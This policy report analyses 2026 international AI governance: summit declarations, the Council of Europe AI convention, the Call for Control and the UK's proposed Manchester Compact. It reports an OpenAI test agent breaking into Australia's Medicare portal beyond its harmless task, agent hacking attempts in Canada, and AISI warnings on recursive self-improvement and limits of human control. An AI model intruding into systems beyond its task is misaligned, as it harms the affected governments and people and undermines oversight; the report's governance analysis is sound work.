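India hosted the first summit of the series in the global South. The 2026 declaration covers seven themes, including skills, science, energy efficiency and access to AI resources. The words "safety", "risk" and "frontier" do not appear in it, while "voluntary" appears ten times. In the one passage on secure AI, the governments recognise the importance of security and of "industry-led voluntary measures", and say that it remains important to understand "potential security aspects" better.

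The Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists Australia, Canada, Singapore and the UK as endorsers, along with the US, China, Russia and Iran. News reports give different totals because governments kept joining. The embassy's list has 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund. It includes Bangladesh, which joined late, but not Costa Rica or Guatemala, which did too. Adding those two gives the total of 91 in The Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (2026).

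The UK's decision to sign the New Delhi declaration is hard to reconcile with its refusal to sign the Paris statement. If the Paris statement failed to address the harder questions of national security, the New Delhi declaration addressed them even less. One explanation, the more favourable to the UK, is that the declaration contains almost nothing on global governance, so signing it could not commit the UK to an approach it found unclear. The other is that the US signed this time, so the UK no longer had to choose between its partners. Both may be true, but only the second explains why security concerns no longer kept the UK from signing.

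The hosts did much to change the summits' subject, since each host chooses the theme and neither France nor India wanted to repeat the British one. In Paris, Emmanuel Macron, the French president, argued that AI needs rules but also wanted less red tape, and Ursula von der Leyen stressed innovation and open-source technology. India wanted investment and cheaper access to computing power and AI tools. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reported a "$200 billion boost". The change of president in Washington also removed the British agenda's strongest supporter from 2023.

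The change was also reasonable for most of the countries at the New Delhi summit. A government whose hospitals and schools have hardly any AI has more use for affordable tools than for a discussion of models it will never build. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* describes the result approvingly as a shift from "theoretical hazards" to spreading AI's benefits. "Theoretical" soon became a poor description, because seven weeks after the summit Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release over its hacking abilities.

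Most of the safety work that survived no longer needed a summit. Bengio's team published a new edition of its report in the same month, AISI went on testing models, and the Network kept its own programme. The New Delhi summit added the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice that any country can adapt. Free software such as Singapore's would suit it well. But by 2026 summit organisers had stopped asking governments to agree on anything about frontier risks. Norway and Finland sought such agreement at the UN, where they launched the Call for Control.

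### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the EU. In May 2024 it adopted its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, the first binding international treaty on AI. CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024) explains that the treaty covers AI systems from design to decommissioning and that countries outside Europe can join.

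A state that ratifies the treaty must ensure that AI activities are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, listed its more specific duties in Parallel Parliament's *AI Superintelligence Debate* (2026) as risk management, transparency, accountability and remedies. For example, a person refused a benefit by a public authority using an AI system should be able to learn enough about the decision to challenge it.

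The treaty's duties apply fully to public authorities and to companies that act for them. For other companies, each state must deal with the risks but can choose how. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* records three declarations of that choice so far. Norway will apply the treaty's main chapters to private companies, the EU will do so through its AI Act, and Ukraine will take "other appropriate measures". The UK and Canada have not yet declared a choice.

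The convention has large exemptions. It does not cover national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with people's rights. Most of AISI's work on unreleased models therefore falls outside it, and until a model is released, so do the dangers ministers described in Seoul. The convention deals mainly with the harms Amnesty complained about after Bletchley.

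The treaty's enforcement is light. States report on their actions to a conference of the parties, and no new court can punish a state that does too little. According to Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights*, commentators objected to the weak enforcement and to the loopholes. The criticism is fair, but a state that ratifies the treaty accepts a legal duty, which none of the summit texts impose.

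By October 2026, 20 states and the EU had signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI, but only the EU had ratified it, in May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The convention enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. The EU is not a member, so the treaty still needs four more ratifications, at least three of them from Council members.

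The UK signed the convention on the first day, 5 September 2024. Shabana Mahmood, then justice secretary, called it "a major step", according to Verdict's *US, Britain and EU sign new AI treaty*. In January 2026 a minister praised it for setting a clear international baseline. Clement-Jones asked in February and again in June when the UK would ratify it, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. He reminded the minister of the government's statement that "existing laws and measures will be enhanced" after ratification. British governments normally make any necessary changes to the law before they ratify a treaty, so the delay in ratifying is partly due to the delay over AI legislation at home.

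Canada, which took part in the negotiations as an observer, signed the treaty on 11 February 2025, the day the Paris summit ended. Its AI bill, which could have helped to carry out the treaty, had lapsed a month earlier.

Australia also helped draft the convention, according to Data Phoenix's *The Council of Europe opened a first-ever international legally binding AI safety*, so it can sign at any time. A September 2024 article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian foreign policy think tank, argued that signing early would show commitment and push the government towards stronger limits on public-sector use of AI, but warned that Australia would also have to do more at home. In the week the treaty opened for signature, Husic was consulting on mandatory guardrails and publishing voluntary ones. The government later moved away from the mandatory guardrails, which probably explains much of its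 lack of interest in the treaty.

Data Phoenix does not list Singapore among the states that drafted the convention. A country outside the Council of Europe that did not help to negotiate the text can join only by invitation, once the convention is in force and all the existing parties agree. Singapore cannot be invited yet, because only the EU has ratified the convention and it is not in force. Singapore might not want an invitation anyway, since it has preferred voluntary guidance and might not welcome a European body's standards on democracy.

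## Responding when an AI system causes harm across borders

The summit declarations from Bletchley to New Delhi contain no procedure for telling another country that an AI system has done damage there. Three of the four governments faced incidents in 2026 in which one could have helped. In June an OpenAI agent broke into a health statistics portal in Australia. In September a research firm reported that AI agents had tried to get into a Canadian government website. In November the UK and Canada dealt with attacks on government systems in the same week, and both suspected that the attackers had used AI tools.

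### What the affected government has to do

The government first has to notice the intrusion, which can be difficult because public websites receive automated requests all day and an AI agent's requests can look much like the rest. Officials then have to trace the intrusion to whoever ran the model, which is hard because agents often run on rented computers shared with many other customers. They also need facts that only the developer has, such as what task the agent was given, which files it copied and whether it visited other countries' systems. A foreign company does not have to answer an official's questions, and a formal request through the courts can take months. The government should also warn its partners, preferably before it has the full story, because the same agent may have visited their systems too.

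Responding is easier after an accident than after an attack. When a developer's own agent goes wrong, the company has records and can tell the victim. Criminals and hostile states will not tell their victims. If they use a company's model through its ordinary service, the developer may still find traces of them, but if they run an open-weight model on their own machines, no developer has records to search.

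### Australia: the Medicare portal

An OpenAI agent got into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service portal on 18 June 2026, according to White, in *Global AI cybersecurity concerns face new twist following Australia Medicare portal breach*. Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was internally testing an experimental model. The agent had the harmless task of looking up public spending on medicines, and nobody had told it to break in.

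Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, learned of the breach from an email on 10 September, 84 days after it happened. Anthony Albanese, the Australian prime minister, made it public in New York on 23 September. The 84 days include both the time OpenAI took to notice the breach and the time it then took to tell Australia. Better monitoring would shorten only the time taken to notice.

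The Australian government established that the agent had accessed both public and non-public files (Coker, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, 2026). Albanese said the government did not believe the agent had accessed personal information (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). Hall went further than the government's account by describing the files as health care records (*OpenAI’s agent hacking Australia is a warning for governments everywhere*). By 12 October, the government still knew of no personal medical records the agent had opened.

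Albanese criticised OpenAI's handling of the incident and commissioned a review. By 29 September the company had apologised and promised an Australian task force to prevent further breaches, according to AAP's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet ran the review with several other bodies, including the Australian AI Safety Institute, according to *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), an article from Bot Mutiny, a website that tracks AI incidents. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations.

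PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident* called the timing and method of OpenAI's first disclosure inadequate, but considered the company constructive after that. It also criticised the government. Procedures for malicious cyberattacks were well designed, but officials were unsure whether an accident like this was new, so they did not give the wider implications early attention. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) also describes emails and texts that show delays in Canberra. An AI institute ought to be able to tell officials quickly whether an agent's behaviour is new. Australia's institute was only a few months old, but it would have been more useful in the first days than in the review.

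### Canada: two failed attempts and a serious breach

On 30 September the AI research firm Transluce said that AI agents had tried to hack a Canadian government website, according to Reuters' *AI agents tried to hack a Canadian government website, research firm says* (2026). The target was Library and Archives Canada, and The News International's *AI agents targeted Canadian government website in failed hacks* (2026) describes the two attempts as rudimentary. According to The Jerusalem Post's *AI agents targeted Canadian government website in failed hack attempt*, Transluce said the tactics matched those of agents from around the same time that it had linked to OpenAI, but it did not confidently attribute the attempts to the company.

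A day earlier, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security had responded to reports of such activity in its *Statement regarding reported activity targeting Government of Canada websites* (2026). The Centre said it had no indication that anyone had compromised government systems, and that public websites routinely receive automated and potentially malicious requests. It did not confirm that AI agents were responsible, say whether its own staff had noticed them, or mention the Canadian AI Safety Institute.

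The November case was much more serious. On 25 November the foreign ministry discovered a breach of NEXCOL, its online system for export permits. The Irish Times' *Canada latest target in wave of AI-enabled cyberattacks* (2026) notes that these permits cover products as sensitive as nuclear reactors. The ministry had restored all services by 28 November and announced the breach on 30 November, in Global Affairs Canada's *Statement by Minister of Foreign Affairs on cyber security breach* (2026). Anita Anand, the foreign minister, told officials that day to contact the affected users, five days after the discovery. *More than 125,000 files compromised in Global Affairs cyberattack* (Caruso-Moro and Niari, 2026) reports that the breach compromised about 125,000 documents and affected some 4,600 people and organisations.

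The role of AI in the confirmed loss of data has not been established. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Statement from the Office of the Chief Information Officer* (2026), officials had detected unauthorised activity in government networks over several weeks that "appears" to come from attackers with AI-enabled tools. Organisations elsewhere had detected similar incidents. The government has not publicly named the attackers or the model.

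### The UK: the Department for Work and Pensions

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays state pensions and benefits, detected an incident on the night of Thursday 26 November and took a range of services offline. According to *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by a cyberattack* (Pylas, 2026), it confirmed on Saturday that the incident was a deliberate attack. Payments continued, but on Monday claimants still could not use the online services. The department had found no evidence that it had lost customer data.

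Bot Mutiny's *DWP Cyber-Attack Enabled by AI, PM Burnham Says* (2026) reports that Burnham ordered an urgent investigation and a quick review of every department's cyber defences. The NCSC and the Government Cyber Coordination Centre are investigating. Reports of the response do not mention AISI.

On 30 November Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the speed and nature of the activity indicated an attack with AI tools. Later in the same answer he said that the government was "confirming" it. Downing Street said only that the evidence "suggested" AI that day. Martin (2026), in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*, adds that Burnham did not explain whether AI had helped human hackers or carried out the attack itself.

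Speed alone is weak evidence, since attackers had fast automated tools long before they had language models. Investigators may know more than they can publish. But Burnham was proposing the Manchester Compact that same day, so he had a reason to emphasise AI. Even if he is right about the tools, he was warning about AI escaping human control, which is a different problem from people using AI to attack a government.

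### The four cases side by side

| | Medicare portal, Australia | Library and Archives Canada | NEXCOL, Canada | DWP, UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How it came to light | Email from OpenAI | Report by an outside research firm | The government's own detection | Detection on 26 November |
| Time until the public knew | 97 days after the breach, 13 after the government learned of it | Attempts reported on 30 September | 5 days after discovery | Attack confirmed within 2 days |
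| Established | An OpenAI agent accessed non-public files | No sign of a successful breach | Data loss affecting about 4,600 people and organisations | A deliberate attack and a long outage |
| Suspected or unknown | How much it means for other systems | Who ran the agents | Use of AI, identity of the attackers | Use of AI, identity of the attackers |
| Public role of the AI institute | Took part in the later review | None | None | None |

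Only the Medicare case is a confirmed example of a model from one country doing damage in another. The November attacks probably crossed borders too, but neither government has said publicly where they came from.

### The channels that exist

The main joint warning came on 22 June 2026, four days after the Medicare breach, when the Australian government did not yet know about the breach. In *The AI shift in cyber risk*, the heads of the Five Eyes cyber agencies said they expected frontier models to transform both attack and defence within months. They asked organisations to reduce the number of exposed systems, fix known flaws faster, deal with outdated technology, control who can log in, and rehearse for an incident (Defence Connect, *AI is ‘rapidly transforming’ cyber security risk, Five Eyes agencies warn*).

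This was good advice. The Canadian cyber agency and the NCSC have both since said that attackers with AI mostly exploit familiar weaknesses. But the advice was for possible victims and did not require developers to report what their own agents had done. Two of the five governments also had to shut down services five months later, which shows that good advice takes a long time to implement on every old government computer.

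National cyber agencies handle most of the practical response. They can examine a compromised system, help a department isolate it and pass technical details to their foreign counterparts. The Canadian agency also works directly with developers of advanced AI. In November these arrangements worked roughly as governments had intended, though too late to protect the export files. The arrangements are less suited to an accident caused by a developer's AI agent, because there may be no attacker to identify and the most useful evidence is held inside a company.

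Governments are left to rely on voluntary reports from developers. OpenAI eventually told Australia about the Medicare breach, and according to the PM&C reviewers, both OpenAI and Anthropic later disclosed comparable incidents outside the country. If OpenAI had reported the breach in June, other governments could have spent the summer checking their own systems. The information-sharing clauses in the bilateral agreements might have helped Australia pass on a warning, but the published clauses set no deadline for doing so. It is unclear whether Australia warned the UK or Canada in the 13 days before Albanese's announcement.

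Singapore is outside the Five Eyes. It can read the published statement, but it relies on its own Cyber Security Agency and on separate arrangements, such as its cyber memorandum with the UK, for confidential warnings. It also hosts a regional centre where ASEAN countries' cyber response teams exchange information. Singaporean law already requires owners of critical computer systems to report serious incidents to the Cyber Security Agency within hours. Because that duty falls on the victim, it would not help with a breach the victim had failed to notice.

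Being outside the Five Eyes is a bigger disadvantage for Singapore in an attack by a hostile state, where intelligence agencies may be the first to know. It hardly matters in a case like the Medicare one, because Australia is a member and still found out from a company's email. Singapore would gain more from having a named contact at each large developer.

### Should developers have to report incidents?

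The Australian reviewers want the government to consider compulsory reporting, with fixed deadlines, of misaligned behaviour as well as cyber incidents. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that accepting this recommendation creates no duty to report and sets no start date. Legislation planned for 2027 may include such a duty, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026).

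Developers know far more than anyone else about what their models do, and the reviewers argue that competition pushes them to move quickly, so regulation should give them an equally strong incentive to be safe. Voluntary reporting also penalises honest developers. OpenAI disclosed a breach that Australia had not found, and a prime minister denounced it in front of the world's press. A rival that kept quiet about a similar breach would have avoided that criticism. If every developer has to report, honest ones no longer stand out, and governments can see whether similar incidents are happening in several countries.

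Testing before release, the usual answer to dangerous models, would not have helped here. Narayan, the UK's AI minister, told developers in October not to release systems whose risks they cannot control, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK AI Minister* (2026). But the Medicare agent was an experimental model in an internal OpenAI test, so it could have broken into the portal even if OpenAI had followed that advice.

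Requiring companies to report incidents also carries risks. Agents make many odd requests, and most do no harm. If developers had to report every failed attempt like the two in Canada, cyber agencies might receive too many reports to notice an important one. A short deadline would force companies to report before they understood what had happened, and some first reports would be wrong. Companies might also look less hard for incidents, since they would only have to report those they found. They would have even less reason to look if a report could lead to prosecution, and Australia is also considering a criminal offence of failing to prevent harm.

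A reporting duty on developers would probably have done little about the DWP and NEXCOL attacks either, because a developer can only report misuse that it detects. The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill instead places duties on important services and their suppliers. Enforcement is also difficult because Australia can fine a company that does business there but has little power over one that does not. The reviewers want more AI companies to open research and safety offices in Australia to increase the government's leverage.

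These objections are mostly about how to design the duty, and a narrow duty would avoid the worst of them. A developer could have 72 hours to notify a government after finding good reason to think its system has entered that government's computers without permission or taken non-public data. The first notice could be a few lines to the national cyber agency, with details to follow, and prosecutors should not be able to use that notice as evidence against the company. The agency would have to pass the warning to its partners, including those outside the Five Eyes, and involve its country's AI institute from the first day. Developers could report failed attempts in a quarterly summary.

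Incident reporting would be needlessly expensive if several countries used different forms and deadlines, which is one reason Burnham wants it among the principles of the Manchester Compact. But Australia does not need to wait for a global agreement. OpenAI has already promised Australia a task force, and Australia could reasonably start by asking the company for a dated commitment to report incidents within 72 hours.

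## Seeking an international agreement on frontier AI

In the autumn of 2026 several governments began seeking rules that every frontier developer would have to follow, whereas a reporting promise from OpenAI to Australia would cover one company and one country. Norway and Finland gathered leaders' signatures at the UN for the Call for Control, which Australia, Canada and Singapore signed. The UK is working through the G20, which includes the United States and China and which it will chair in 2027.

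### The Call for Control

The Call grew out of phone calls and text messages between leaders. *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (NTB, 2026) reports that Jonas Gahr Støre, the Norwegian prime minister, was responding to warnings from inside the AI companies. He argued that governments would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of their products. *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) reports that Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, agreed to join within ten minutes of getting Støre's text.

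The Finnish presidency published the Call on 21 September with 22 signatures. Two were Finnish and one was Ursula von der Leyen's for the European Commission, so the list covered 20 countries. By the next day there were 21, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, and other leaders can still join. In the text that the President of the Republic of Finland published, the signatories call for three things:

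- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and ensure that all regions have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds.

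The text's strongest word, "mandatory", appears in its demand on companies. But only a government can make testing compulsory, because a company can later drop a rule it has adopted, and the signatories did not promise any laws. The demand on UN members is softer, since a state can explore an institution for years without creating one. The signatories also set no deadline and did not define the thresholds, which ministers had agreed to do in Seoul before dropping the task. Even so, this was the firmest text on frontier risks that Australia, Canada and Singapore had signed since Seoul.

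Albanese signed for Australia after his government learned of the Medicare breach but before it made the breach public. Singapore's signature is more surprising, given its preference for voluntary guidance. It probably helped that neither the US nor China had signed, so Singapore was not siding with one against the other. The signatories also included Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Kenya, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates, which made them look less like an exclusively Western group.

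The UK was not on the 21 September list of signatories. France was also absent, although Carney had discussed AI regulation with Emmanuel Macron shortly before. Of the 19 countries in the G20, only Australia, Canada, Germany, South Africa and Türkiye had signed.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, thought the leaders should go further. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, welcomed the calls for coordination but wanted practical solutions that matched the urgency. Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self-improvement*, demanded that companies immediately restrict how far they use AI to build better AI. The Call contains no such limit. Its signatories ask for tests of finished models, which would miss much of what happens inside a company during development.

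### Burnham's offer to broker a deal

At the UN that week, Burnham presented Britain as an "honest broker" that would use its G20 presidency to reach a global agreement on AI, Stanciuc reported. *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency* (Koopman, 2026) reports that Burnham also argued that governments, rather than technology companies, should make the biggest decisions about AI.

The G20 presidency gives the UK control of the agenda and a year of preparatory meetings, but no power over the other members. The G20 has no permanent staff, its declarations are not binding, and it normally works by consensus, so one large member can weaken or block a text.

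### AISI's letter of 29 November

Burnham's case for urgency draws on a briefing from AISI's directors, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). It describes how far AI companies already rely on their current models to develop the next ones.

ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German blog post, summarises the letter's figures. OpenAI reported that for each day one of its researchers works, AI agents under that researcher's direction do almost six eight-hour days of work, up from half a day at the start of the year. The agents complete almost half of the research tasks that take several hours without human help. At Anthropic, AI models lead 26 per cent of research and development under human supervision, compared with less than 1 per cent in February. METR, an independent evaluator, estimated from internal data that models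 are improving about twice as fast as before.

Agents at OpenAI now do almost twelve times as much work per researcher as at the start of the year, yet METR estimates that progress has only about doubled in speed. This is probably because agents still need help with many tasks and experiments have to wait for computing power.

In the AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, which came out on the same day as the letter, the institute explains why this could still get out of hand. Better AI can do more research, and that research produces better AI. If the process needed no people at all, it would be recursive self-improvement. An example with invented numbers shows why experts disagree about how fast this could go:

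- Suppose a new generation of models takes 12 months to develop, and each generation halves the time needed for the next. The next ones take six months, three months and so on, and in theory any number of generations would fit into two years.
- Now suppose that half of the original 12 months goes on experiments that AI cannot speed up. A generation then takes at least six months, however good the models become.

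AISI does not claim to know which of these is closer to the truth, and notes that progress could slow down as well as speed up. It is concerned that models could gain dangerous skills in hacking or biology before anyone has had time to measure those skills and test safeguards. Each generation of models would also shape the next, so an unnoticed flaw might carry over. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports AISI's judgement that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems.

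### The Manchester Compact

Burnham presented his proposal to the House of Commons Liaison Committee on 30 November. According to the UK Prime Minister's Office, he wants the G20 to agree on four guardrails. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing the risks. The public should be able to trust that AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and that bad actors cannot get hold of it.

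He had spoken two days earlier to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and planned to speak to Sam Altman of OpenAI. He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. This should help the negotiators, because the July reorganisation spread responsibility for technology across several departments and other countries need to know who speaks for Britain. But the committee also has to promote AI's opportunities, so its ministers will have to weigh a strict agreement against investment.

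AISI's proposed standards are due first, before the G20 meets in Miami. The UK then has until the leaders' summit in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to the Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026).

The G20 already has one compact on AI, which the US produced as 2026 host in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 2 September. In the US Commerce Department's *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), the signatory pledges to invest in training and reskilling "on a voluntary basis". The published text leaves the signatory's name blank, and much of the wording, such as the pledge to expand hiring, could apply to a company as well as a country. It mentions risk only in supporting "risk-based approaches" to deploying AI in each sector.

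| | Call for Control | Manchester Compact | AI Prosperity Compact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 21 September 2026 | Proposed 30 November 2026, for agreement in 2027 | 2 September 2026 |
| Sponsor | Norway and Finland | UK, as next G20 president | US, as G20 host |
| Human control | AI stays under human direction, oversight and control | People can tell when AI goes wrong and step in | Nothing |
| Testing | Mandatory before deployment, with enough access for evaluators | Independent experts can check how developers manage risks | Nothing |
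| Incidents | Shared reporting of serious ones | Developers report them quickly | Nothing |
| New institution | UN members to explore one | None in the proposal | None |
| Main benefit promised | Access to expertise in all regions | AI for science and medicine | Jobs and skills |

The British proposal is much closer to the Call than to the American text. It leaves out the Call's word "mandatory" and its new institution, the two parts most likely to offend the US government. Burnham could therefore have accepted most of the Call, and its signatories should find little to object to in his guardrails.

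### Bringing in the United States and China

The UK's plan depends on at least some cooperation from the two countries where most frontier developers are based. In September, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the US rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI as Yoshua Bengio addresses the Security Council* (2026).

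The Council met on 23 September, at France's request, for its first session specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that international talks on AI must not turn into "global governance". The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that the Chinese ambassador took the opposite position.

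China's support is hard to take entirely at face value, because Beijing risks little by backing international governance while Washington is certain to refuse it. It is less clear whether China would let foreign experts test an unreleased Chinese model with its safeguards off, as AISI does with American models. Any meaningful version of Burnham's third guardrail would require something similar.

The Center on International Cooperation mentions a narrow deal between the US and China on AI incidents. If the two rivals can agree on incidents, the reporting guardrail is the most promising place to start with the G20. Both countries would report facts after something has gone wrong, without having to accept a foreign judgement on whether a model is safe.

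Both countries also endorsed the Bletchley and New Delhi declarations, which suggests that the UK can get both to sign an agreement that asks little of them. An agreement without American support is also possible. The US boycotted the G20 summit in Johannesburg in November 2025, and most of the other leaders still adopted a declaration. But American absence would weaken an AI agreement more than it would most G20 texts, because the US could tell its companies to ignore the agreement.

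Støre told Zeff and colleagues that, in the American view, the only thing that matters is beating China. If that is accurate, arguments about catastrophe will not persuade the White House, but arguments about security might. The US government insisted on checking new models before AISI did because it wanted to secure its own systems. It therefore already accepts that outside testing is useful, and the UK could build on that.

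### Brokering while relying on American companies

The UK has the knowledge and contacts needed to broker an agreement. Few other governments have tested so many unreleased models, and the heads of the main AI companies take the prime minister's calls. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, credits AISI with keeping the UK in touch with the US and China, but adds that its position is delicate as calls for regulation grow.

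An honest broker also needs to be able to annoy both sides, and the UK is weaker in this respect. AISI's access depends on the companies' goodwill and, as September showed, on Washington's tolerance. During the negotiations, both British ministers and the Americans will know that a proposal Washington dislikes could lose AISI access to the next model. Nothing in the public record shows the UK softening a text for this reason, but the compact's failure to mention mandatory testing is the kind of change one would expect.

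China has its own reasons to doubt British neutrality. The UK belongs to the Five Eyes, and AISI worked with its American counterpart to assess Kimi K3, a Chinese model. The finding that the model lagged behind American ones may be accurate, but Chinese officials would probably prefer an arbiter that had not published it jointly with a US agency.

The UK's absence from the Call's first list may help it a little in Washington, since Trump attacked global controls on AI the day after the Call came out. But it also means the UK starts without the goodwill of some 20 governments that had already agreed on something similar. After the UK's refusal in Paris, those governments may wonder whether it will again wait to see what the Americans do.

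Inviting a co-chair would make the British role more credible. Singapore would be a sensible choice, given its record of hosting Chinese and Western researchers together. It is not a G20 member, but G20 hosts regularly invite non-members.

### Checking whether anyone keeps the promises

Global controls on AI would be harder to verify than the nuclear arms treaties to which supporters often compare them. Inspectors can count missiles, but a trained model is a file that somebody can copy in minutes. Large data centres are easier to find because they use a lot of electricity, but it is hard to tell from outside whether one is training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions.

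The four guardrails differ a lot in how easily outsiders could check them, and independent evaluation is the easiest. A government can publish which models its institute tested, for how many days, and whether the institute had a version without safeguards. If a developer releases a model without a test, everybody can see that the test is missing.

Incident reporting can be only partly verified, because nobody can count the incidents that companies do not disclose. But outside researchers and victims will find some of them, as Transluce did with the Canadian website. With an agreed reporting deadline, each discovery could be used to check whether the developer had reported the incident in time.

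Human control is the most important guardrail and the hardest to verify. AISI's directors believe that nobody can yet reliably show that safety methods will hold for stronger systems, so a government that agreed to this guardrail in 2027 could not prove that its companies were complying. It could ask for partial evidence, such as the share of research that AI leads, the number of agents running at once and how much of their work people review. ai-monitor puts the number of agents running at once on Anthropic's internal platform at about 30,000, which suggests that people could read very little of their work.

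Nearly all such figures come from the companies. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied the ones in the letter, and even METR's estimate relies on internal data. A company that expected these numbers to trigger restrictions would have a reason to define "AI-led" research more narrowly. The agreement therefore needs common definitions and some right for outsiders to inspect the records.

The guardrail on public confidence is a very weak commitment. Opinion polls could measure public confidence, but people's confidence in a product may not match how safe it is.

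A useful compact would set numerical requirements for testing and incidents and describe control as still a research problem. AISI's standards will be an early sign of whether such a compact is likely. If they specify access, deadlines and evidence, negotiators will have definite terms to accept or reject. If they only restate the guardrails at greater length, the Manchester meeting will probably have much the same result as the one in New Delhi.

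### Whether 2027 is soon enough

The Manchester summit takes place almost exactly a year after Burnham proposed the compact. If METR is right that models are improving about twice as fast as before, that year will bring roughly as much progress as two years at the old pace. The share of Anthropic's research led by AI grew from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent in about nine months. It cannot keep growing at that rate, but it could easily be above half by the summit.

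The delay is made worse by open-weight models, which should match GPT-6 Astra's hacking skills and be free to download by the spring of 2027. Once people have downloaded these models, developers can't recall them, whatever they promise in November about access or reporting.

In Canada too, AI minister Evan Solomon told journalists on 3 December that an international body needs to be in place very quickly (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*).

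In the UK's defence, international agreements rarely come faster. The Council of Europe's AI convention is still not in force more than two years after its adoption. A non-binding compact avoids that wait, but a rushed text would leave AISI little time to work out which standards can be met, and the US and China would be less likely to sign it.

The UK can reasonably leave a global declaration until the summit in November 2027, but the first practical safeguard should come sooner. Developers could agree to AISI's standards early in 2027, and ministers could settle incident reporting at a preparatory meeting in the spring. If neither has happened by the summer, leaders are unlikely to agree on both during the two-day summit.

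### An agreement among middle powers

The alternative is for willing countries to start without the two AI superpowers. Carney has proposed an international "technology stability" board that would help set norms and limits. *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that Solomon discussed an international AI safety organisation with his G7 counterparts on 22 September. When reporters asked him the next day whether Canada was leading the effort, he talked about Canada's domestic work instead, according to The Canadian Press. Canada therefore put forward the idea in September but seemed reluctant to be seen leading it.

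The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which Carney chaired from 2011 to 2018. The G20 created that board in April 2009, about seven months after Lehman Brothers collapsed, by enlarging an existing forum. Its members agree on standards for banks, apply them through their own laws and review one another's performance, but the board cannot fine anyone. It would be a good model for AI in some ways, since countries could start with few legal formalities and the reviews would give them a reason to keep their promises.

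The weak point is domestic enforcement. Financial regulators already had legal power over banks in their own countries, but most of the governments behind the Call have no frontier developer and no law that lets them demand a developer's models. A board of such countries could set excellent standards that no important company would have to follow.

Together they do have some leverage. Von der Leyen signed for the Commission, which enforces EU rules in a market that American companies would not want to lose. The Netherlands also signed, and a Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that chip manufacturers need to produce the most advanced processors. But the countries concerned depend on the United States for security, so it is hard to imagine them using those machines as leverage against Washington. More realistically, twenty governments could refuse to buy AI services from any developer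 that had not let an independent institute test its models or had hidden an incident.

The UK had seemed to favour this approach in April 2026, when it named Canada, France and Germany as middle powers it wanted to work with on AI security. By the end of the year Germany and Canada had signed the Call, while the UK was pursuing a larger group. In November the UK tried to connect the two efforts through a statement with Norway. The Cabinet Office records that the ministers want "more complementary and interoperable" international governance of AI, including advanced AI, but the text does not mention the Call. It also leaves coordination on the British side to the business department, so Burnham's new committee will have to keep this work consistent with the compact.

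A smaller coalition has a large advantage over the G20 because none of its members is trying to stop an agreement. Carney answered Støre in ten minutes. The coalition's main risk is that the US government treats it as a hostile bloc and tells American companies not to cooperate. It could also let governments feel they have acted while development in California and China continues unchanged.

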